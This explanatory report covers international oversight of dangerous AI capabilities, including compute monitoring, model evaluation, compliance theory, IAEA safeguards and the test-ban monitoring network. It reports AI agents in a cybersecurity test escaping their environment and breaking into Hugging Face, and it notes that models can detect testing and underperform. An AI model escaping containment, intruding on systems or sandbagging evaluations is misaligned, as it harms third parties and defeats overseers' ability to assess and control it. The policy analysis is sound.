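# International organisations for overseeing dangerous AI capabilities when states differ in capacity

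## What has to be monitored, and which states can do it

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is states' joint effort to monitor, and where necessary restrain, AI systems that could do serious harm outside the country that built them. Governments and researchers have proposed several organisations to do this, many modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, and a few institutions with narrower duties already exist. All of them face the problem that companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, while a cyberattack or engineered disease that such a model helped to produce could reach any state. Most members of a worldwide organisation would therefore be unable to do the monitoring themselves.

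A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks or evading human control. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Because that level rises as models improve, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power in its definition of frontier AI. Dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in frontier models, but they spread as cheaper models catch up and as some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download.

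*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run AI models, measured in specialised chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards against misuse work. *Verification* is a check by another party that a state or company is following an agreed rule. A state's *monitoring capacity* is the staff, equipment, legal powers and access it needs to find out what people are building, running or trading on its territory.

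### Four tasks, and who can carry them out

Oversight requires someone to know where the large computing clusters are, to test models, to investigate incidents, and to have legal power over the developers.

Clusters are the easiest of these to watch, at least in principle. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and the electricity to run them, and both leave traces in customs records, building permits and power contracts. The chip supply chain is also concentrated. At several steps a single firm holds 80% or more of the world market, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of scientists that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The panel names ASML in Europe for lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for leading-edge production and Nvidia in the United States for chip design.

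In the same preliminary report, of July 2026, the panel put 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. These figures leave out any hidden clusters, which an inspector would most want to find. They also show where clusters are located but not who owns or rents them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a University of Oxford count in which only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power for advanced AI development, which leaves about 160 UN members with none.

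Monitoring compute helps oversee the development of new models, but it is much less useful for models that already exist. The panel notes that once a developer has released a model's weights, the developer can't see how people use the model or withdraw it, and others can remove its safeguards through further training. A dangerous capability could therefore be in use in a small state that has no large computing cluster.

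The panel gives several reasons why testing is difficult. Models memorise published answers. Tests also become too easy to distinguish well between strong models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models now answer around 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and could then underperform, whether or not they were instructed to. A model that looks harmless by itself may also behave differently once someone gives it tools and lets it work unattended, so testing has to cover the whole deployed system. Some of the more promising methods examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but they require access to the weights, which the developers of closed models control. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that most countries, including many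 advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all.

States with less capacity may be better placed to test for risks specific to their own languages and conditions. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and safeguards may not fit how people use the technology locally. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A regulator in Nairobi might think to test for it, but an evaluator in London or San Francisco probably would not.

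The third task is to investigate incidents like the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was under control and the FBI knew of it.

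Nearly everyone who could then demand answers was American. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and by September the Senate was also investigating, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that no redactions mattered to their conclusions except those they flag. Observers in Europe had less information. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body of small technology firms, complained in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it.

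Finally, the developer's home state has an advantage in legal power that is hard to match. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, citing concerns that users could get round the safeguards. Anthropic switched both off for all customers. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues against reading this as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe, and may well be right about the motive. Still, few other governments could have issued an order that cut off users everywhere.

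The European Union comes closest, because developers want its market, but its institutions depended on the companies' goodwill until the enforcement powers of its AI Office began on 2 August 2026. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to one model, while Anthropic, citing short notice, declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber agency about another. It is unclear how much the new powers cover. IAPP points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face incident was a released product, sold in Europe, whose provider must report serious incidents. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, focuses on the unreleased model and reads the EU's AI Act as exempting tests that take place before a model reaches the market. If that reading is correct, the EU has power over products but very little over what happens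 inside a laboratory in California, and a country with a small market could not count on even the power over products.

### Twenty-four countries compared

Governance capacity is harder to measure than compute, which is fairly easy to count. The most detailed recent attempt is by Qiao and colleagues, published in November 2026 under the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. They assessed 24 countries, of which 13 were high-income, eight were upper-middle-income, and three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) were lower-middle- or low-income. Their framework divides six dimensions into 22 indicators, and those into 130 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The researchers looked for public evidence of each fact available by 31 August 2026, then gave every country one of five grades on each indicator. They call the top two grades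 "relatively stable arrangements". They did not combine the grades into national scores or a ranking.

The table gives one indicator from each dimension.

| Dimension | Indicator | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Adversarial testing, system-level evaluation and safety audits | Under 40% |
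| Verification and compliance | Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | Responding to incidents, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | Permissions, responsibility and traceability for AI agents | About a third |
| Coordinated governance and capacity-building | Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | Under 30% |

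Countries find it easier to write standards and attend meetings, and more than half also do well on taking part in international bodies. Fewer do the practical work. Only about a fifth have stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed. For incident reporting, the figure is a quarter, or six of the 24 countries. These six may have fewer than six separate systems, because Qiao and colleagues credit EU law to each of France, Germany and Italy.

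High-income countries did much better overall than the upper-middle-income and poorest groups, which performed at a similar level. The poorest group had only three countries, so little can be concluded from comparing it with the upper-middle-income group.

The method behind these grades is careful in some respects. It does not count a general cybersecurity law unless the law mentions AI, and it does not treat adopting a rule as implementing it. But the grades can still be too low or too high. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that tests models in secret, or publishes little, looks weaker than it is. The assessment also covers businesses and research institutions, so a country can earn credit for adversarial testing because a company there published results on its own model, even if no public authority there can test other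 developers' models. The researchers chose countries partly for how much public information they offered. Qiao and colleagues decline to extend their findings beyond the sample, but it would be surprising if the other 170 or so countries did better.

According to figures from the UN's trade and development body, cited by the UN panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

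*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution about scoring states. It examines a widely used model for grading national cybersecurity, which assessors have applied more than 120 times in over 85 countries, mostly through workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil-society groups. A country can score well for having run a public-awareness campaign even if it reached nobody. Indexes made specifically for AI agree poorly with one another, with an average correlation of only 33 to 47% in a comparison of seven that the paper cites. Donors use scores of this kind to decide where assistance goes, so a wrong score can send help to the wrong place. An international AI body that judged its members by paperwork would have the same problem.

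### Cannot or will not

If a treaty obliges every member to report the large computing clusters on its territory and one member reports nothing, it may be hiding something, or its government may not know how to find out what a data centre contains. These two failures look alike from outside but call for opposite responses. A state that is hiding clusters should be pressured, while a state that lacks the expertise needs some money and a trained engineer. If other members misjudge the cause, they may punish a state for being poor, or give an unwilling state more time by patiently offering it help.

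Scholars of international law have argued for three decades about whether states that break treaties more often do so by choice or for other reasons. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, set out what came to be called the managerial view. They argued that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general, so "states usually keep their word" and "states cheat whenever it pays" are both starting assumptions, and they chose the first. On their account, when a state falls short, the cause is often an ambiguous treaty, a lack of capacity to do what it promised, or a change in social and economic conditions since it signed, rather than a decision to cheat. A treaty does not need perfect compliance, only a level that its members find acceptable given what they want it to protect. They concluded that compliance improves mostly through clarifying rules, talking disputes through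 and helping struggling members, with punishment in a minor role.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the enforcement reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is generally high and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but rejected the inference that enforcement is therefore unimportant. States choose which treaties to write and sign, and they often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. If a treaty required no change, its members would comply perfectly without sanctions, but it would achieve nothing. Downs and colleagues therefore looked at a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a member gains by cheating while the others comply, and the larger the penalty needed to deter cheating. This pattern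 appears in one set of multilateral environmental agreements, where depth and the extent of enforcement correlate at 0.74.

Few studies directly test whether capacity affects compliance. One, on the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, found evidence against all three managerial explanations. The text was clear, the parties had had enough time, and states with more political capacity did not comply better. However, most of the parties were European states with working environment ministries, so the result may have little bearing on countries without one.

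For AI, the enforcement and managerial schools may each be right about different members. A limit on training frontier models would be a deep obligation for the United States and China, which have plenty of capacity and much to gain by cheating, so the enforcement argument looks stronger for them. A duty to report clusters or pass a law would require little sacrifice from most other states but may require skills they lack, so the managerial remedies make more sense for them. This division is imperfect because a state can choose to be incapable. A government that hopes to attract data centres, for example, has a motive to keep its regulator small. Punishment and help both require someone to detect the failure first.

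### What comparisons of many treaties show

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022, PNAS) provides the broadest evidence on whether treaties work. It covers 224 studies, with a meta-analysis of the 82 of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not, and enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to make them more effective.

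That finding substantially supports Downs and colleagues. It does not settle the question for weak states, because an average effect across a treaty's members does not show why any one of them fell short, and lack of capacity may have caused some of the failures. Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked more through socialisation and shared norms than through long legal processes, which is closer to the managerial view.

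Monitoring arrangements also differ in who holds power within them. At an AI-safety hackathon in 2026, a small team coded 128 arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database for three things: *access*, the authority to see and inspect; *recourse*, the ability to challenge a finding; and *burden*, the amount of reporting and compliance required. Few of the agreements contain hard verification, and most rely on talks and on what states declare about themselves. Burden rises almost in step with access, while recourse lags behind both. Two-party agreements have more inspection and heavier obligations, while agreements with many members have more consultation and weaker inspection powers.

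If the pattern carried over, small members of an AI body would get a seat and a complaints procedure, while the states that hold the compute would still do the real inspecting. This work was done quickly and deserves less weight than the meta-analysis. Its main limitation, which the team acknowledged, is that the coding records whether a mechanism exists but not which states bear it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore appears mild, although it requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons but does not subject the others' arsenals to the same scrutiny. For the same reason, a reporting duty counts as one burden whether a state has five hundred officials to carry it out or none.

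The best-known comparison made with AI in mind also leaves out capacity. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purpose, core powers, governance structure and non-compliance of five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US-Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the chemical weapons organisation, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Among its lessons are that verification is essential and that a share in a technology's peaceful benefits gives states a reason to join. It does not cover what members must be able to do for themselves, or who helps those that cannot. Its cases of non-compliance are Iran's secret nuclear programme, Russia's halt to nuclear inspections, Syria's use of chemical weapons, Russia's blocking of updates to export lists, and the Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons.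 All five involve governments that had the means to comply and allegedly chose not to, rather than states that lacked the staff or money.

### The example state and six questions

A small state might have one large data centre, owned by a foreign company, but a digital regulator with a staff of five and nobody who can evaluate an AI model.

The regulator knows that the data centre exists because the government issued the building permit. It could probably find out how many chips are inside by asking. It could not tell whether those chips were training a new frontier model for a customer abroad or answering ordinary users' questions, and if the operator handed over its logs, none of the regulator's five staff would know how to read them. The state's law applies to the building, but the owner and the developer answer mainly to governments elsewhere. After an incident like the one at Hugging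 Face, the state's officials would learn about the investigation from the news. The state does control its territory, so inspectors from abroad would need its consent to enter. It also has a reason not to inspect the data centre closely if the data centre pays a large share of its taxes.

Six questions bring out how an international organisation would treat such a member:

1. Who does the monitoring: the organisation, the member itself, other states or the companies?
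2. What must a state with little capacity do? A duty to let inspectors in is far lighter than a duty to inspect.
3. What help does it get, in money, training, equipment or legal drafting?
4. What happens when it fails, and does the answer depend on whether it could have complied?
5. Who pays?
6. What does the record show?

For the nuclear, chemical and biological arrangements, much of the answer comes from the experience of real members with small governments. Most of the AI organisations are too new to provide such evidence or exist only on paper, so we use the example state instead.

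## Nuclear safeguards: the International Atomic Energy Agency

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology without spreading nuclear weapons. At first it inspected only particular plants and shipments, usually because a supplier insisted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to accept checks on all its nuclear material under a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* with the agency. Those five have voluntary agreements covering plants they choose to offer.

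*Safeguards* are the accounting, inspection and analysis the agency uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026) reports that the agency applied them in 192 states by July 2026. Guinea and Somalia brought their first safeguards agreements into force that year, apparently leaving Equatorial Guinea as the only member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without one.

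### From a plant's books to a yearly conclusion

Safeguards start with plant operators, who record every receipt, shipment and loss of nuclear material. A national authority compiles these records and sends them to the agency as declarations. It also sends the design of each plant, which inspectors need to know where material could leave unnoticed. The agency acknowledged in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to its members, that its effectiveness depends largely on these national systems. If the national authority is weak, its declarations arrive late or contain errors, and inspectors spend their time resolving problems in the records.

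Inspectors then visit and compare the records with the material on site. At a power reactor this is mostly counting, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies. A partly autonomous device can now check spent fuel in a storage pond by detecting the faint blue glow the fuel gives off. At plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. The samples go to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, or to a network of approved laboratories run by 13 states and the European Commission. These laboratories do the analysis, so members do not need that ability, which most of them lack.

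Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last inspection, and many cameras send their data to Vienna automatically. These tools are meant to maintain what the agency calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material has been. If the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure everything again.

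Beyond checking what a state has declared, inspectors also look for undeclared nuclear activity. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths for analysis. A few microscopic particles can show that somebody enriched uranium in a building, and to what level. In June 2025, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran. Analysts in Vienna also compare states' declarations with satellite images, trade data and published research.

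In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The International Atomic Energy Agency puts more safeguards effort into some states than others. For each state, staff estimate how long it would take to obtain material for a bomb by each plausible route. They concentrate on routes that are short, especially those of two years or less, and on routes that involve the most sensitive material. Inspectors therefore spend far more time in a state with an enrichment plant than in one with a university laboratory. In June 2025 the agency had safeguards equipment in only 59 states.

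The agency draws a conclusion about each state once a year. A weaker conclusion covers only declared material. The strongest, called the *broader conclusion*, is in the IAEA's words that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which means that staff also found no sign of undeclared material. For 2025 the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the necessary inspections, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

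The IAEA could not draw its broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside the country's control kept inspectors from some of its declared material in 2025. The agency drew the narrower conclusion instead and found nothing to suggest a weapons programme. This is a rare example of an inspectorate publicly distinguishing a state's inability to comply fully from a refusal to do so.

### How much missing material matters

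A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency thinks a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kg of that isotope. For low-enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the state would have to enrich the material further. These figures are conventions and arguably too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kg of plutonium. But everyone can plan around them, and AI oversight does not yet have an equivalent.

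A hypothetical plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 120 kg, receives 60 kg and ships 55 kg, so it should hold 125 kg at the end. When the staff stop production and measure everything, they find 123.8 kg.

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock) = (120 + 60) − (55 + 123.8) = 1.2 kg

The gap could arise without theft, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and every measurement has an error. If the combined errors at this plant have a standard deviation of 0.8 kg, the gap is 1.5 standard deviations. A plant with no theft would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Inspectors would probably accept the balance if their own measurements agreed with the operator's. A gap of 8 kg would be ten standard deviations, and the operator would have to explain it in detail.

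Material accounting becomes less effective as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can account for it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so accounting alone could not reveal the loss of one bomb's worth. The agency therefore relies more on cameras, seals and instruments that measure continuously at large plants, and it helps run an on-site laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan.

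### States with almost nothing to inspect

Many states have no reactor, and their only nuclear material may be something like the depleted uranium that shields a hospital's radiotherapy machine. Full reporting would waste their officials' time and the agency's. Since the 1970s, such states have been able to suspend many of the reporting and inspection rules by adding a *small quantities protocol* to their safeguards agreement. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the protocol is meant to lighten the burden while keeping the agency's conclusions sound.

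To qualify, a state must have no nuclear material in a *facility*, such as a reactor or fuel plant, and only small amounts elsewhere. The limits include 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Uranium at lower enrichment counts less toward the 1 kg limit.

The original protocol suspended a state's duty to send an initial report of its nuclear material and the agency's right to inspect, so the agency had to take the state's word that it qualified. A government could also build most of a reactor before it had to tell the agency. In June 2005 the agency's Board agreed that the protocol was "a weakness of the safeguards system", as the Arms Control Association reported, and that September it adopted a stricter text. The table compares the older rules with the main changes, which are listed in a Japanese handbook chapter, JAEA's *少量核物質の保障措置*.

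| | Full agreement | Original protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report of all nuclear material | Required | Suspended | Required |
| Notice of a new facility | On the decision to build | About six months before nuclear material arrives | On the decision to build |
| Agency's right to inspect | Yes | Suspended | Yes |
| Routine inspections | Yes | Suspended | Suspended |
| Open to a state planning a facility | Not applicable | Yes | No |

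Under the revised text, a small state still needs only an official who can compile a short report, notice if somebody imports nuclear material, and arrange a visit if inspectors want one.

The Board could not impose the revised protocol on states that already had the original. According to the IAEA's *Board Moves to Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards System*, 76 states had protocols in force when the Board acted, and each had to agree to the change through an exchange of letters. Fifteen years later, Grossi was still writing to 31 countries to ask them to switch. By June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 had the original. These states, about half of all those with safeguards agreements, report little and are rarely inspected.

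The agency has stopped drawing a yearly conclusion for the 13 states. This is a mild penalty, with no automatic loss of aid or votes, and it is not a finding about whether a state has done anything wrong. Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the delay, because an exchange of letters takes almost no resources. Neglect seems more likely than defiance in most cases, since a foreign ministry has little reason to prioritise the exchange if its country has no nuclear industry. Five states, including Mongolia and Zambia, switched in the year to June 2025.

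Saudi Arabia, by contrast, had plenty of money, but it kept the original protocol while it planned nuclear power stations and built a research reactor in Riyadh, so inspectors had few rights there. In September 2023 its energy minister announced that the kingdom would give up the protocol, according to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), and the change took effect in the year to June 2025. The full agreement now applies, including inspections of declared facilities, but the Saudi government could have granted the agency this access years earlier.

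### Help, shared inspectorates and the wider bargain

The agency trains the people who run national accounting systems. In the year to June 2025 it held more than 20 training events for them, attended by at least 358 experts from 147 states. A nine-month traineeship took eight young professionals from countries including Togo, Rwanda and the Philippines. The agency also sends advisory missions, on request, to review how a state's system works, as it did in Bolivia and Cameroon that year.

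The IAEA's most intensive programme, COMPASS, works with a few governments at a time. The cycle that began in January 2024 covered Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana, with support from 17 states and the European Commission. In the year to June 2025 the programme delivered 20 activities, including two joint reviews of national regulations, two training courses and a mock inspection. This comes closer than a week's course in Vienna to what a five-person regulator would need. But four countries per cycle is slow progress, and the activity figures don't show whether a state's declarations improved afterwards.

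Some states share safeguards work with their neighbours. Euratom, the European nuclear community, has its own safeguards system, under which European Commission inspectors check operators throughout the EU. A small EU member can therefore rely on inspectors that it could not afford to employ alone. Argentina and Brazil, former rivals that both ran secretive nuclear programmes, inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, as Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* describes. Both countries had capable engineers, but they had no reason to believe each other until Brazilian inspectors began checking Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors began checking Brazilian ones.

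The IAEA works alongside both bodies, sometimes sharing equipment, but draws its own conclusions. A regional inspectorate could in principle be too lenient towards its own members, and the IAEA's separate check guards against that.

The NPT also promises states without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspection. The agency runs projects in medicine, agriculture and industry, and for a government with no reactor, help such as a cancer clinic is a stronger reason to belong than a safeguards conclusion. According to the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of states that works together on NPT matters, 146 IAEA members have taken part in this technical cooperation, including 35 of the world's least developed countries.

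A state that accepts stricter inspection does not get more technical help in return. Inspection is a binding duty, but the help depends partly on what richer members decide to give, because much of the money for technical cooperation comes from voluntary contributions.

### Who decides and who pays

A Board of Governors with 35 member states oversees the inspectors. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing Board each year gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced member from any region those ten leave out. In practice, 13 states hold seats this way, several of them almost permanently. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

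This arrangement kept the states with the most nuclear knowledge, and the most to lose from inspection, inside the system. It also means that smaller states take turns on the Board while the big nuclear powers stay. No state has a veto, however, so the Board can act against the wishes of a major power.

If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can demand a remedy, cut off the agency's assistance and suspend the state's privileges as a member. It cannot impose sanctions or force its way into a building, and must report cases that need such measures to the UN Security Council. Each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has a veto there, so the states that can block enforcement are the same ones that the treaty exempts from compulsory safeguards.

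Members pay for inspections through their yearly dues. The United States and China owe 45% of the budget between them, or about $250 million, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article. That implies a total of roughly $550 million. The article puts the number of inspectors at about 800, though this probably includes everyone in the safeguards department. Recruitment is slow. In the year to June 2025, 11 new inspectors completed the six-month introductory course and 11 more started it.

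Both of the largest contributors have been paying late. In June 2026 Grossi warned the Board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid that year's dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA*. A member loses its vote once it is more than two years in arrears, but a large contributor can do a lot of damage before then. A small state gains no extra influence by paying on time, while wealthy governments make extra voluntary payments for work they care about, and the opinion article argues that this risks giving them too much influence over the agency's priorities.

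### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

During the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it where it should be. Meanwhile, Iraq was building a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre the inspectors were visiting. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers to search the country, and within months they had found the main enrichment sites.

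Iraq had the capacity to comply, but its government chose to deceive the agency, which lacked both routine access to undeclared sites and the information to justify demanding it. More training for Iraqi accountants would not have helped, because the declared accounts were in order.

The agency's main fix was the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved as a model text in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice when they are already at a nuclear site. They can also take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. Only for states with a protocol in force does the agency draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material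 in the state remains in peaceful use.

No state has to accept the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. For a country with no nuclear industry, it adds little beyond a short declaration, so weak capacity cannot be the reason it is not in force in all 47 of the remaining states.

Saudi Arabia is among the states without the protocol. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* that a planned nuclear agreement with the United States would neither require the protocol nor bar the kingdom from enriching uranium. US lawmakers had not approved the deal by mid-November 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, it would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. IAEA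 chief Grossi's praise for the deal is hard to reconcile with the Iraqi case, because quick access to declared sites, though useful, would not by itself have uncovered Iraq's programme.

### Iran since 2002

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors then established that Iran had hidden nuclear material and experiments from them for years. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it provisionally, without ratifying it. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. The Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and later imposed sanctions, but Iran kept enriching.

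A 2015 deal with six major powers did more to limit and monitor Iran's nuclear programme than the UN Security Council's orders had. In exchange for relief from sanctions, Iran limited its enrichment, applied the Additional Protocol again and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and stopped giving early notice of new facilities. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have not had access to the centrifuge workshops since then, so the agency does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

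On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety.

When the attacks began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, most of which inspectors had verified. This stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors have not seen it since the attacks began, although Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that they should normally verify such material every month under the agency's guidelines.

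Inspectors returned for a time. By November 2025 they had visited many of the undamaged facilities. Iran allowed access to such sites until early 2026 but refused access to the bombed ones. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped all inspections again. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and was never the main concern.

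Satellite images have been a poor substitute for inspections. Early in 2026 analysts saw vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but they could not tell whether the uranium was still inside. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the first attacks began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

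Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible under threat of attack. In *Statement of H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi before adoption of the resolution*, its ambassador, Najafi (2026), pointed out that the 2025 bombing started the day after the Board's finding. Iran also fears that confidential information could leak from the agency, and it cites a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. This objection deserves some weight, because an accurate declaration of where the uranium is would also help anyone planning to bomb it. The agency's own General Conference has condemned attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities.

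The threats do not explain why Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, or why it failed to account for the undeclared sites before it was bombed. The agency has lost access mainly because Iran lacks the political will to grant it, not because Iran lacks capacity. Iran has an experienced atomic energy organisation that kept accounts for 22 declared facilities, although reaching buried material may now be difficult. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board in November 2026 that Grossi had repeatedly found no technical reason to keep inspectors away. The attacks have made political will harder to restore, and they twice ended inspections outright.

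Grossi asked Iran for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). When the Board met on 19 November, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

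## The nuclear test-ban organisation: one monitoring network for all members

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. To detect them, one international body runs a worldwide network of sensors and offers the results to every member. The sensors can detect a test from abroad because the explosion shakes the ground in other countries and may release gases that drift across borders. A government that tests a bomb therefore has less control over the evidence than Iran had when it stopped most of the IAEA's inspections by keeping inspectors out.

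The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. In the meantime, a preparatory commission in Vienna builds and runs the network for the 187 states that have signed. Most people call the commission the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is the name of the organisation it is preparing for.

### From a sensor to a bulletin

The network, called the International Monitoring System, will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. The table shows how many stations the CTBTO had certified as meeting its technical standards by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

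| Technology | What the stations detect | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive dust and, at some stations, radioactive gas | 73 | 80 |

The CTBTO's monitoring network had 307 working facilities out of a planned 337, including 14 certified laboratories. The CTBTO certified another infrasound station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026. Engineers from the University of Alaska Fairbanks brought in about eight tons of equipment by sea and built the station in 20 days (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, 2026).

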